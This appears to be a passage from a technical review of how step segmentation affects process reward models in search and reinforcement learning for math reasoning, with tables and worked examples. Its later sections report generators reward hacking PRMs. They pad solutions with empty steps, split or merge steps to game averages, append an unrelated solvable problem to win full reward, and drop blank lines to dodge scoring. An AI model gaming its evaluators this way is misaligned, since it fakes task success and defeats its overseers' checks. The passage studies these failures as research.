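With random positions, three of the PRMs scored 0.2 to 1.0 points lower and ASPRM-M scored 1.1 points higher. The percentages are consistent with a test on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, where the differences amount to 3, 15, 4 and 13 problems. If two sets of positions led to one right and one wrong choice on 5% of the problems, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 8 problems by chance alone. Even the two larger differences are therefore weak evidence.

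Liu, Lu and colleagues interpret the result as a strength of their PRMs, which they say generalize to new kinds of scoring point because they were trained on many. The result also means that cutting at low-confidence tokens brings little benefit when best-of-N scores finished solutions. This test gives little support to the claim, in a survey by Zheng and colleagues, that confidence-based cuts produce sharper PRM judgements.

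The differences between PRMs are larger, but they don't isolate the effect of segmentation. ASPRM-L and ASPRM-M were trained on the same data with the same cuts, yet they differ by 4.6 points at low-confidence tokens, so the base model matters a good deal. Among the PRMs built on Llama, the one with confidence-based cuts leads by 1.75 points, but among those built on Mistral, the one with such cuts trails by 0.68 points.

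The training data differ as well. Both AdaptiveStep PRMs were trained on solutions from one generator, whereas Math-Shepherd's data came from several models. ER-PRM's labels used 16 continuations per step instead of eight. A clean comparison would require training the same base model twice on the same solutions, once with each segmentation.

The test also used the minimum score throughout, and more scores tend to lower the minimum. Every solution gets exactly five random points but a varying number of line breaks or low-confidence tokens, so the number of scores can change along with their positions. Under the last-step rule, the positions would make no difference as long as each set included the end of the solution.

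Scoring positions seem to matter more when search intervenes mid-sentence. Liu, Lu and colleagues also used the PRM to choose single tokens. Whenever the probability of the generator's most likely next token fell below the confidence threshold, the PRM scored several likely tokens and the search kept the highest-scoring one. The baseline is a single solution generated by always taking the most probable token.

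| Test set and generator | No PRM | Math-Shepherd | ER-PRM | ASPRM-M | ASPRM-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Mistral | 77.10% | 75.66% | 75.13% | 77.33% | 79.53% |
| GSM8K, Llama | 81.80% | 81.73% | 81.58% | 82.56% | 83.47% |
| MATH-500, Mistral | 25.00% | 27.60% | 27.80% | 26.80% | 28.60% |
| MATH-500, Llama | 38.80% | 41.00% | 38.60% | 41.20% | 42.00% |

On GSM8K, both PRMs trained on steps split at line breaks lowered accuracy, while both trained on steps split at low-confidence tokens raised it. A PRM that has only learned to score complete lines may well give poor scores after half an equation. The pattern is weaker on MATH-500, where Math-Shepherd's PRM beat ASPRM-M by 0.8 points with one generator and lost by 0.2 points (one problem) with the other. The gains over the baseline were also not measured at equal budget.

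### Cutting at entropy peaks

Entropy measures how widely the generator's probability is spread over all possible next tokens. If p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities of the possible tokens, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Low confidence and high entropy often coincide, but not always. If the generator gives one token a probability of 0.95 but samples another with a probability of 0.05, confidence is very low, but entropy is only 0.20 nats. If four tokens are equally likely, the sampled token has a higher probability, 0.25, but entropy is 1.39 nats. Confidence-based cuts therefore fall at tokens the generator was unlikely to choose, while entropy-based cuts fall where several continuations were plausible.

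Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, cut at the five tokens with the highest entropy, dropping any that lie within ten tokens of an earlier cut. A solution therefore has at most six segments, whatever its length. This limits the product's bias against solutions with many steps, but segments get longer as solutions do. Six equal segments have 20 tokens each in a 120-token solution and 200 each in a 1,200-token solution.

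In PRPO, the high-entropy token starts the next segment, whereas in AdaptiveStep the low-confidence token ends the current one. This matters if the generator makes its mistake at that token. AdaptiveStep scores the solution immediately after the mistake, but PRPO scores it just before the mistake and then not again until the end of the next segment.

Ding, Lv and colleagues used these segments to train a generator on PRM scores. Accuracy on MATH was 64.4% with entropy-based cuts, 29.8% with equal-length segments and 2.4% with random cuts. Training on final answers alone gave 61.2%. They suggest that random or equal-length segments often mix right and wrong reasoning, so a single score for a segment rewards some errors or penalizes some sound reasoning.

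Cutting at random positions did far less harm in AdaptiveStep's best-of-64 test. One likely reason is that training applies a segment's score to every token in it, and the effects accumulate over many updates. Best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged and succeeds as long as a correct solution scores highest. The drop to 2.4% is therefore not an estimate of how much random cuts would hurt search.

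Entropy cuts usually need extra constraints. *Believe Your Model* (2026) cut wherever entropy exceeded 0.672 and got steps that were too short, so it added a minimum step length of 200. *Pinpointing crucial steps* (2025) requires a minimum distance between cuts and moves each cut to the end of a sentence. *TRACES* notes that entropy-based cuts often fall between equations and need access to the generator's internals. They therefore can't be used when only the text of a solution is available.

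A fixed entropy threshold can also make the number of steps depend on whether the solution is right. In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) averaged the entropy within each step of solutions to problems from the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Entropy fell to almost zero by the end of correct solutions but stayed noisy in wrong ones, with occasional sharp peaks.

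Suppose a threshold divides a correct solution into 10 steps and a wrong one into 15, and the PRM scores every step at 0.95. The products are 0.60 and 0.46, so the correct solution ranks higher only because it has fewer steps. But Gwak and colleagues also found that entropy varied widely among both correct and wrong solutions. A wrong solution that the generator wrote with high confidence would be divided into few steps, which would raise its product in the same way.

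### Generators that mark their own chunks

Xiong and colleagues fine-tuned a generator to mark coherent chunks as it writes. A chunk should have one purpose, such as setting up an equation or checking an answer, and a new chunk should begin when the purpose changes. They made the training data as follows:

1. Sample 16 solutions to each of 20,000 problems and keep up to four correct ones per problem.
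2. Have a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, divide each solution eight times according to the rules for chunks.
3. Keep only the divisions that reproduce the original text exactly.
4. Fine-tune the generator on the marked solutions.

The 1.5-billion-parameter generator averaged 9.6 steps per solution when the researchers split its text at blank lines, and 6.0 chunks after fine-tuning. For the 7-billion-parameter generator, the number fell from 9.9 to 6.8. Solutions also became about 4% to 5% longer, so each chunk contains more text on average than a blank-line step did. Accuracy on MATH-500 barely changed, going from 44.2% to 44.7% for the smaller generator and staying at 73.3% for the larger one, so there is no sign that either generator reasons worse.

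Xiong and colleagues also trained PRMs on both kinds of steps, which gives a more direct comparison of segmentations than AdaptiveStep's. Some PRMs were ordinary classifiers, while others wrote an analysis before giving a verdict and were trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct verdicts. The labels were either hard value labels or relative labels, which mark a step as good if the success rate after it stays above a set fraction of the rate before it. The table gives error-detection F1 scores on ProcessBench for models with 1.5 billion parameters.

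| PRM | Labels | Blank-line steps | Learned chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | hard value labels | 27.5 | 27.2 |
| Classifier | relative labels | 23.9 | 24.1 |
| Writes an analysis first | hard value labels | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Writes an analysis first | relative labels | 31.0 | 36.2 |

Segmentation made almost no difference to the classifiers, the type of PRM used in most of the search studies above, but the PRMs that write an analysis gained 3.7 and 5.2 points. Xiong and colleagues think chunks remove uninformative steps from the training data, and that reinforcement learning is more sensitive to such noise. The chunks also reduced the number of steps to label from 5.5 million to 3.5 million.

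Part of the gain may come from the benchmark. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) describes a similar generator for long reasoning, with training data prepared by a method modelled on ProcessBench's. The method replaces all line breaks with spaces and has a language model divide the text again. If ProcessBench's steps resemble learned chunks, a PRM trained on chunks has an advantage on ProcessBench that it might not have on text cut at blank lines.

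ProcessBench also measures error detection, not search. Xiong and colleagues tested search by letting the generator rewrite a chunk up to five times when the PRM rejected it. With the larger generator, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 73.3% to as much as 79.0%. But all of these searches used learned chunks, so the results don't show how much the segmentation contributed.

Learned chunks depend less on layout, but the generator still places the boundaries. Having a separate model divide finished solutions would avoid this, but it would take extra compute, and beam search needs the boundaries before a solution is finished.

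### Cutting the same text into more steps

Suppose the PRM scores each step of a correct three-step solution at 0.95, and still scores each step at 0.95 when a finer segmentation cuts the same text into nine steps.

| | Three steps | Nine steps |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.857 | 0.630 |
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 14% | 37% |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The second row assumes that the PRM has a 5% chance of giving any sound step a low score by mistake, independently of the other steps. This matters for the minimum because a single false alarm can lower it.

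Splitting a solution into nine steps instead of three need not change the last score, because that score comes at the end of the same text. It could change if the PRM scores only the newest step, since the last of nine steps covers less of the solution than the last of three.

With ideal scores, the product would not change either. If a step has a 0.95 chance of being right and is split into three equally risky parts, each part should score about 0.983, and the product is still 0.95. The product drops to 0.630 in the example because the PRM scores short steps no higher than long ones. Real PRMs may partly adjust for step length.

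Lower products don't affect the ranking if every candidate changes in the same way. Splitting every step into three, each with the original step's score, would cube all the products and preserve their order. The order can change when the segmentation cuts some candidates more finely than others. A wrong solution in three paragraphs, each scored 0.90, has a product of 0.729. It ranks below the correct solution if the correct one is split into three steps, with a product of 0.857, but above it if the correct one is split into nine, with a product of 0.630.

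False alarms do the most damage when few candidates are correct. If three candidates are correct and false alarms are independent, all three candidates get at least one false alarm in 0.3% of cases with three steps each and in 5% of cases with nine. With only one correct candidate, the figures are 14% and 37%. Cutting solutions into many short steps and scoring them by their lowest step score is therefore riskiest on hard problems.

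Finer cuts can still be worthwhile if they help the PRM detect real errors. Suppose a wrong solution contains one bad step, and the PRM detects it half the time when the solution has three steps. Counting false alarms on its other steps, the wrong solution gets at least one low score 55% of the time, compared with 14% for a right solution, a difference of 41 percentage points. With nine steps, the PRM would have to detect the bad step about 66% of the time for the same difference.

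### Which errors each kind of cut exposes

A PRM gives each step one score. Its input includes all the earlier text, so it has access to an error in the middle of a long step, but the error gets no separate score. The step's score also covers the rest of its text, which may include several correct statements and a confident conclusion.

Cutting at newlines works well for errors that fill a line, such as a wrong equation, but exposes much less when the generator writes a whole calculation as one paragraph. Cutting at blank lines exposes errors in equations that the generator sets apart, but it also creates steps with nothing to check, which can cause false alarms and lower the product of the step scores.

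An example from Xiong and colleagues shows how a larger chunk can obscure an error. The solution simplifies x + yi − i + 2 to (x + 2) + yi, dropping the −i. When steps are cut at blank lines, this equation is a separate step and the PRM scores it immediately. In the learned chunk, the equation follows an introduction and a correct expansion of another expression, and a formula for a magnitude comes after it before the PRM gives a score. The larger chunk makes the purpose of the calculation clearer, which may help a PRM that writes an analysis, but the score has to cover the rest of the chunk as well as the wrong equation.

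Confidence-based cuts expose doubtful arithmetic well because they often fall inside mathematical expressions. They are less effective against errors that the generator makes with confidence. Suppose a solution to the notebook problem misreads the offer and states that the discount applies only to orders of eight or more, and the generator gives every token a high probability. Line breaks would give that sentence a score if it stood on its own line. A confidence-based rule might make no cut until the end of the solution, where the answer of 28 dollars follows from the misreading. The minimum and the product would then have no early score to penalize the error.

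Entropy-based cuts have the same weakness, but they may be useful when a solution corrects itself. Ding, Lv and colleagues cite evidence that entropy peaks often fall on words such as "wait" and "however". A cut before "wait" lets the PRM score the error before the correction begins. The minimum and the product then penalize the solution even if the correction succeeds. If the error and its correction share one long segment, all three rules may score the solution as though the error had never occurred.

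## How step length sets the number of selections search makes

Beam search scores and prunes candidates at the end of every step, so segmentation determines how often it does both. The table compares two segmentations of a 480-token solution under the beam search of Snell and colleagues with N = 16 and M = 4, which scores 16 candidates per round and keeps four. It assumes that all candidates are about equally long.

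| | 8 steps of 60 tokens | 24 steps of 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates scored | 128 | 384 |
| Rounds of pruning | 7 | 23 |
| Partial solutions dropped | 84 | 276 |
| Tokens the generator writes | 7,680 | 7,680 |

The number of pruning rounds is one less than the number of steps, because a vote chooses among the finished solutions after the last step. The generator writes the same amount of text in both cases, but with 24 steps, search applies the PRM three times as often.

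Step length can also determine whether a search reaches an answer. In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), beam search splits steps at blank lines and runs for at most 20 steps. The same solution text would reach its answer if split into 8 steps but would hit the limit first if split into 24.

### Three effects of shorter steps

Shorter steps let search drop real errors sooner, but they also give it more chances to select a step because of a scoring error. They may also make the PRM score at points unlike those in its training data. A change in accuracy can come from any of these effects.

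The benefit of early pruning is clearest when the scorer never makes a mistake. Suppose each of three consecutive steps has a 50% chance of being right. A search that writes four versions of each step, and continues from a right one whenever it finds one, gets through all three steps 82% of the time. If it instead writes four versions of the whole three-step block and chooses once, each block has a one-in-eight chance of being entirely right, and the search succeeds 41% of the time for the same amount of text. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives a general reason. When the rewards of the parts add up, most long blocks have a total close to the average, so the number of samples needed to find a much better one grows exponentially with block length.

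Now suppose the scorer does make mistakes, and each round of pruning has a 2% chance of dropping every partial solution that could still succeed. At least one of these solutions survives 7 rounds 87% of the time, and 23 rounds 63% of the time. Using 23 rounds would be as safe as using 7 if the risk per round fell to about 0.6%. Shorter steps might lower the risk because less can go wrong in each one, but they also give the PRM less text to tell candidates apart with.

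A small scoring error can grow through repeated use alone, as Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*. In their example, a generator writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and a string is correct if it contains no *c*. The scorer's value estimates are exact except for strings ending in *a*, which it overestimates by a factor of 1 + ε. If ε is 0.1, a procedure that picks each letter in proportion to the scores picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. It writes a string of eight *a*'s 1.45 times as often as it should, and a string of 24 *a*'s about three times as often.

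For strings of H letters, the overall distortion grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it levels off. Every string in the example is correct, so the distortion affects which correct strings appear but not accuracy.

There is also an upper limit on how far repeated selection can pull text away from what the generator would write by itself. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) uses it for a search that keeps one partial solution and continues it with the best of n sampled blocks, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves it. The distance is measured as KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions:

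KL divergence ≤ (ln n − (n − 1)/n) × expected number of blocks

With n = 4, the limit on the distance is 5.1 for 8 blocks and 15.3 for 24. A single choice among finished solutions would need about 440 candidates to have a limit of 5.1 and about 12 million to have a limit of 15.3. The actual distance can be much smaller, but the limit shows how quickly the possible pressure on a scorer's errors grows as blocks get shorter.

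Scoring at points unlike those a PRM was trained on can affect search results even if the number of rounds stays the same. In the *AdaptiveStep* tests, PRMs trained on steps split at line breaks lowered accuracy on GSM8K when search used their scores in the middle of a line.

### Variable-Granularity Search

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, changed the number of rounds without moving the step boundaries. Their algorithm, Variable-Granularity Search, adds to beam search an interval g, the number of steps between one use of the PRM and the next. It keeps B₁ partial solutions and writes B₂ continuations of each:

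1. Write B₁ × B₂ candidates from the problem.
2. Score them all with the PRM and select the best B₁.
3. Extend each of these by g − 1 steps, without alternatives or scores.
4. Branch by writing B₂ versions of the next step for each, and return to point 2.

With g = 1 there is nothing to extend, and the algorithm is ordinary beam search. As g approaches L, the number of steps in a solution, the algorithm uses the PRM less often and becomes more like best-of-N. Chen and colleagues call the two equivalent at g = L, but their compute formula gives different totals. With B₁ = B₂ = 4 and L = 12, the algorithm generates 60 steps at g = L, because it extends only the four selected candidates. Best-of-N generates 192 steps, because it completes all 16 solutions.

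The number of steps written is B₁ × (g − 1 + B₂) × L/g, and the number of candidates scored is B₁ × B₂ × L/g. For the same example, this gives:

| Interval g | Rounds | Steps written | Candidates scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 192 | 192 |
| 2 | 6 | 120 | 96 |
| 3 | 4 | 96 | 64 |
| 4 | 3 | 84 | 48 |

A larger g therefore reduces both the amount of text generated and the number of scores computed. It also gives search less to choose between, since at g = 4 only one step in four has alternatives. Merging four short steps into one long step would differ, because search would then compare different versions of all four steps.

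Chen and colleagues split steps at blank lines, pruned by the newest score and chose the final answer by majority vote, so the PRM affected the result only through pruning. They used MATH-500 and 90 problems from the AIME competition, with budgets of 4 to 256 solutions per problem. The preferred interval on MATH-500 differed between three pairings of generator and PRM:

| Generator | PRM | Preferred interval |
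|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Skywork, 1.5B | 3 at its peak, 1 at low budgets |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Skywork, 7B | 2 at medium and high budgets |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Skywork, 1.5B | 1 |

With the strongest generator, g = 3 reached about 88% on MATH-500, while g = 1 needed four times the compute to reach 87.5%. Chen and colleagues conclude that strong generators can write several good steps without checks, while weak ones need frequent checks. The evidence is thin because the pairings also differ in model family and PRM size.

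Within MATH-500, harder problems needed more frequent checks. But on the still harder AIME problems, all three pairings tended to do better with g above 1 at medium and high budgets. Chen and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that the PRM's step scores are less useful on AIME. If so, frequent selection would mostly give search more chances to exploit the PRM.

They also chose g separately for each difficulty level and budget, using 250 other problems. The table shows the version meant to maximize accuracy on MATH-500 with the strongest generator.

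| Solutions per problem | Best-of-N | Beam search, g = 1 | Chosen g | Compute relative to beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 87.6% | 87.0% | 90.1% | 51% |
| 128 | 87.4% | 89.3% | 90.1% | 51% |
| 256 | 87.2% | 88.8% | 90.4% | 59% |

The method leads beam search by 3.1 points with 64 solutions but by only 0.8 points, or four problems, with 128. It also relies on the benchmark's difficulty labels, which new problems do not have.

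The PRM always scores at blank lines, so unfamiliar scoring points can't explain the differences between intervals. But the experiment doesn't separate the effects of early pruning, repeated selection and the number of alternatives that search considers. Repeating it with a scorer that never makes a mistake would show the value of early pruning alone. Another option is to count the rounds that drop every valid candidate, as Yu and colleagues did at a single step length.

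### The GRACE model

Krasniqi, Vejsiu and Dervishi (2026) propose a mathematical model of the best interval in *Granularity-Regulated Adaptive Computational Efficiency for Optimal Verification in Test-Time Scaling*, or GRACE. Their g runs in the opposite direction, from 0 for a single score at the end of the solution to 1 for a score after every step. The other variables are:

- C, the compute budget
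- δ, the chance that one sampled solution is right
- α(g), the accuracy of the verifier (the model that scores solutions)
- N(g) = C / (C_gen + c₀ + c₁g), the number of solutions the budget allows, where C_gen is the cost of writing one and c₀ + c₁g the cost of checking it

Finer checking makes the verifier more accurate but leaves less compute for sampling. The main theorem of Krasniqi and colleagues is that the best g is under 1/2 below a threshold budget and over 1/2 above it. They conclude that fine checking is worthwhile when the budget is large or the problem is hard.

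The model assumes that accuracy always rises with g. That rules out the possibility that a PRM judges short fragments badly. It also defines the chance of success as

F = 1 − (1 − δ)^N × (1 − P_sel)

where P_sel is the chance that the verifier identifies a right solution. By this formula, search fails only if no sample is right and the selection also fails, whereas in practice either is enough. With δ = 0.5 and N = 10, F is above 99.9% even if the verifier never identifies a right solution. More samples always help in this model, so it cannot represent exploitation. It has no rounds of pruning either, because the algorithm writes every solution in full before scoring it.

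The theorem also contradicts the conclusion about hard problems. The threshold is proportional to (1 − (1 − δ)^N₀)/δ, where N₀ is a number of samples. For N₀ = 4, this is 2.95 when δ is 0.2 and 1.25 when δ is 0.8. A high δ means an easy problem, so hard problems need a larger budget before fine checking is worthwhile. The confusion probably arises because Krasniqi and colleagues call δ "difficulty".

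The experiments compare best-of-N using an outcome reward model to beam search using Math-Shepherd's PRM. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generates the solutions to problems from MATH-500.

| Problems and samples | Outcome model, best-of-N | PRM, beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, 4 samples | 88.3% | 85.7% |
| Easy, 32 samples | 89.7% | 87.4% |
| Hard, 4 samples | 41.2% | 43.8% |
| Hard, 32 samples | 55.4% | 63.1% |

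Krasniqi and colleagues write that the PRM does better at both difficulty levels when the budget is high, but it still scores 2.3 points lower on easy problems. On hard problems its lead grows with the budget, whereas Chen and colleagues found that larger budgets favor less frequent checks. The two results are hard to compare because the GRACE experiments change the scoring model and the search method along with the granularity, so they can't isolate any of the three effects of step length.

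### Equal samples and equal compute

Studies often compare searches that produce the same number of finished solutions, but the cost behind that number depends on step length. In the example with 8 and 24 steps, the generator writes 7,680 tokens either way. The cost of scoring them depends on the PRM:

| Tokens the PRM handles | 8 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the new text each time | 7,680 | 7,680 |
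| Rereads the whole solution each time | 34,560 | 96,000 |
| Writes a 200-token analysis before each score | 25,600 | 76,800 |

If the PRM writes analyses and we measure compute by the total number of tokens the two models write, the search with 24 steps uses about 84,000 tokens and the one with 8 steps about 33,000. With the same compute as the 24-step search, the 8-step search could consider about 40 candidates per round instead of 16. An advantage for short steps when both searches consider 16 candidates per round might therefore disappear when both use the same compute.

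Chen and colleagues measure compute in arithmetic operations, but they count each PRM score as if the PRM processed a single token. By their count, scoring makes up about 0.5% of beam search's compute. However, a PRM has to process the whole new step before scoring it, and their totals imply steps of about 40 tokens. Counting those tokens would raise the compute for scoring to about a fifth of the compute for generation, for a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM and a 7-billion-parameter generator.

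Token counts can also obscure differences in how much scoring each method does. *LATTS* (Uscidda, Trager and colleagues, 2025) introduces a search that accepts or rejects each new step according to its score and tries again after a rejection. The paper compares methods by the number of tokens generated, which leaves out the computation used for scoring. In one comparison on MATH-500, *LATTS* and beam search generated similar numbers of tokens, but beam search called the PRM about 80 times per problem and *LATTS* about 20 times.

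The methods rank differently again by running time. In *Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each method aim for 16 finished solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, with steps split at line breaks. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark, beam search reached 56.9% and best-of-N 54.3%. Beam search used 31% fewer generator tokens but took 2.2 times as long. Best-of-N can generate all its solutions in parallel, but each round of beam search has to wait for the previous round's scores, so more rounds add waiting time even if the amount of text stays the same.

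Xu and colleagues tested two Qwen3 generators with 128-token steps for programming and 512-token steps for mathematics and logic. Because step length changed only with the task, the results can't separate the effect of step length from that of the task. Each generator scored its own steps and generated reasoning before each score, but the reported token counts exclude this reasoning. An 8,192-token solution is scored 16 times with 512-token steps and 64 times with 128-token steps.

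## How models trained on step scores learn to split and merge steps

Search can only choose among step boundaries that the generator writes. Training a generator on step scores changes which boundaries it writes, so the same incentives have stronger effects. Suppose a generator uses an unusual layout in one solution out of 1,000. A pool of 16 samples contains that layout 1.6% of the time, and a pool of 1,024 contains it 64% of the time. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes several solutions to each problem, and each update makes the tokens of high-reward solutions more likely. These updates accumulate, so training can make that layout the generator's normal one.

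The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports that models trained on step scores in mathematics often add many correct but unnecessary steps, or write extremely few, without getting more answers right. How the reward combines the step scores largely determines which happens.

### Adding up step scores

The simplest reward adds up all the step scores. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on this sum plus a reward for a correct final answer. The model solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems before training and 30.6% after training with the final-answer reward alone. With step scores added to the reward, it solved 11.2% after one pass through the training problems.

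Its solutions filled up with steps such as "Step ready" and "Step nothing". The PRM correctly gave these steps low scores, 0.12 and 0.13, but any positive score increases a sum. One solution had a total reward of 146, which requires more than 100 steps because no step can score above 1.

### Splitting steps to raise an average

An average doesn't grow automatically with the number of steps, but a model can still raise it by splitting them. The experiments in *ScalePRM*, first posted in December 2025, show this with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the generator. The researchers first taught it to put each step between tags. Their PRM, a 14-billion-parameter language model, writes an explanation and a verdict of right or wrong for each step, followed by a verdict on the whole solution. One of their four rewards was

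reward = 0.4 × (share of steps judged right) + 0.6 × (final verdict)

where the final verdict is 1 or 0. If the PRM finds one wrong step among 4, the share is 0.75. If the generator spreads the same argument over 20 steps and the PRM still finds one wrong, the share is 0.95. With a final verdict of 0, the reward rises from 0.30 to 0.38. A solution with no wrong steps has a share of 1 however finely the generator divides it, so splitting pays only when the PRM finds a fault.

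The training algorithm can magnify even a difference of 0.08. It compares 16 solutions to the same problem, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose all 16 solutions fail, with rewards of 0.30 for half of them and 0.38 for the others. Rescaling turns these rewards into −1 and +1, the same values that training on the final verdict alone would give if half the solutions had succeeded. On problems that the generator can't yet solve, training could therefore mainly reward step count.

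The example assumes that the PRM accepts the steps after the error. *ScalePRM*'s instructions for labelling the PRM's training data include a solution in which two later steps also count as wrong because they build on a wrong number. With such labels, splitting steps raises the share of accepted steps only if those steps come before the error. If the error is in the third of four steps, the share is 2/4, or 0.50. Splitting the first two steps into ten raises it to 10/12, or 0.83, while splitting the last two into ten lowers it to 2/12, or 0.17.

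In the experiment, the average number of steps and the training reward rose together. *ScalePRM* describes a number-base problem that the model solved in 19 steps at training iteration 80 and in 39 steps at iteration 270. Both solutions reach the right answer, 70. Steps 2 to 10 of the later solution cover the same material as steps 2 and 3 of the earlier one. This extra splitting comes near the start, where an error is least likely to have occurred already. A single example can't establish a pattern, however.

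### Merging steps when the reward divides by their number

Another of the four rewards led to the opposite behavior. When *ScalePRM* used it without further penalties, the generator learned to put its whole solution into one pair of step tags. The reward comes from *RL Tango* (2025), which trains a generator and a PRM together. Each right step adds 1/K and each wrong step subtracts 1/K, where K is the number of steps, so the total for a solution can never exceed 1. *RL Tango* divides by K to remove any bias toward a particular number of steps.

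They explain that a single right step earns 1/1, while several steps earn diluted rewards. Dilution alone can't be the whole reason, because twenty rewards of 1/20 also add up to 1. The rest of the explanation is in how the algorithm rescales the rewards. It pools the step rewards from all solutions to the problem, subtracts their mean from each one, divides by the standard deviation, and credits each step with the sum from that step onward. The credit for the first step is therefore

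(total reward − K × mean) / standard deviation

If the mean is positive, every extra step lowers this credit. Suppose one solution has a single step with a reward of 1, another has four steps with rewards of 0.25 each, and the PRM scores every step as correct. The five rewards have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The one-step solution gets a credit of (1 − 0.4)/0.3 = 2, while the first step of the four-step solution gets (1 − 4 × 0.4)/0.3 = −2. Training makes the one-step solution more likely and the four-step solution less likely, although both are correct.

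Solutions merged into a single step usually kept earning positive credit, even though one error could make the whole solution a wrong step with a reward of −1. This happened because the PRM still treated the block as several steps and usually scored the first part as correct.

The same reward worked well in *RL Tango*, where average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 46.1%, compared with 37.0% for training on final answers alone. *RL Tango* lowers the weight of step rewards from 0.1 to 0.001 to limit exploitation, whereas *ScalePRM* uses a weight of 0.2. *RL Tango* also keeps retraining its PRM. Either difference could explain why the collapse appeared in only one of the two studies.

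### The four rewards compared

The table gives *ScalePRM*'s average accuracy on MATH-500 and two years of the AIME competition. Training on known final answers reached 38% on the same measure.

| Reward | Accuracy | Effect on step count without step penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Final verdict only | 41.13% | none described |
| Share of right steps plus final verdict | lowest of the four | grew steadily |
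| Final verdict, applied selectively to steps | 44.0% | grew without limit |
| Final verdict plus step rewards divided by K | 41.19% | fell to one |

Training on the final verdict normally gives every step of a solution the same reward or penalty. The selective version doesn't penalize right steps in failed solutions or reward wrong steps in successful ones. *ScalePRM* attributes the growth in steps to the PRM's difficulty with long solutions, where it marks few steps as wrong. A long solution then gets nearly the full reward if it succeeds and almost no penalty if it fails.

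*ScalePRM* mentions step penalties for the last two rewards but doesn't give their formula or size, so it is hard to tell how much of the accuracy depends on them. The selective version's lead of 2.9 points is also uncertain. Each AIME contest has 30 problems, so solving one more raises the three-test average by 1.1 points. In *ScalePRM*'s main benchmark results, the final-verdict reward scores 85.4%, 30.0% and 20.0% on the same three tests, an average of 45.1%. This average differs from the other measurement of the same reward by 4 points, which is more than the selective version's lead.

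The final-verdict reward needs a different safeguard. A solution gets no reward unless it has exactly one answer tag, one boxed answer and no text after the answer. Without these checks, the generator learned to attempt the problem and then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. The PRM judged the appended problem and gave a reward of 1.0. Training rewards reached this maximum within 50 to 100 iterations, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

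*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a fixed penalty for a related problem, in which models repeat early steps that earn partial credit. Its PRM flags circular reasoning, and a flagged solution loses 0.3 unless it reaches the exact answer. The penalty doesn't depend on step count, so it gives no direct incentive to merge steps.

### Crediting steps with the minimum

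*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) argues that exploitation in training comes mainly from using sums to assign credit. Reinforcement learning normally credits a step with its own score plus all later scores. The paper's method, PURE, instead credits each step up to and including the lowest-scoring one with that lowest score, and gives later steps zero.

The table shows both methods applied to a solution from their training. Their PRM can give negative scores, and the credits leave out the baseline that training subtracts. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out.

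| Step | PRM score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

When the reward is the sum of the step scores, training makes the planning steps more likely and all the solving steps less likely, including the fourth, which scored 0.90. The model can increase its reward by planning at length and never solving anything, and Cheng and colleagues observed this behavior. When the reward is the minimum step score, more planning doesn't increase it. The minimum also penalizes good steps that come before the worst one, much as training on final answers penalizes every step of a failed solution.

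In practice, PURE approximates the minimum by giving the lowest scores the largest weights:

new score = r × exp(−r/T) / (sum of exp(−r/T) over all steps)

Here r is the step's score. As T approaches zero, only the lowest score remains. At the training value of T = 0.1, the new scores in the example add up to −0.66, close to the true minimum of −0.70.

Cheng and colleagues trained their PRM on PRM800K and cut solutions at blank lines. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the generator, training on summed scores collapsed at iteration 25. By iteration 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Training on the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 iterations. Its best version averaged 48.3%, the same as training on final answers. (The paper prints 49.3%, but its five benchmark results average 48.3%.)

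Supplying the final answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%. Most of that gain came from solving nine more problems on AMC 2023, which has only 40.

### What PURE leaves unsolved

In one variant of PURE, Cheng and colleagues subtracted a baseline, the average step reward of other solutions, at every step. This penalizes solutions with more steps, for the same reason as in the *ScalePRM* case, and the model learned to write everything as one step. A blank line marked a new step, so the model merged steps by leaving out blank lines. In their example, a long solution to a geometry problem places the triangle's corners incorrectly and arrives at √545 instead of 30. It contains many separate calculations but no blank line, so the PRM gives it a single score. Subtracting the baseline at every token instead of every step avoided this failure.

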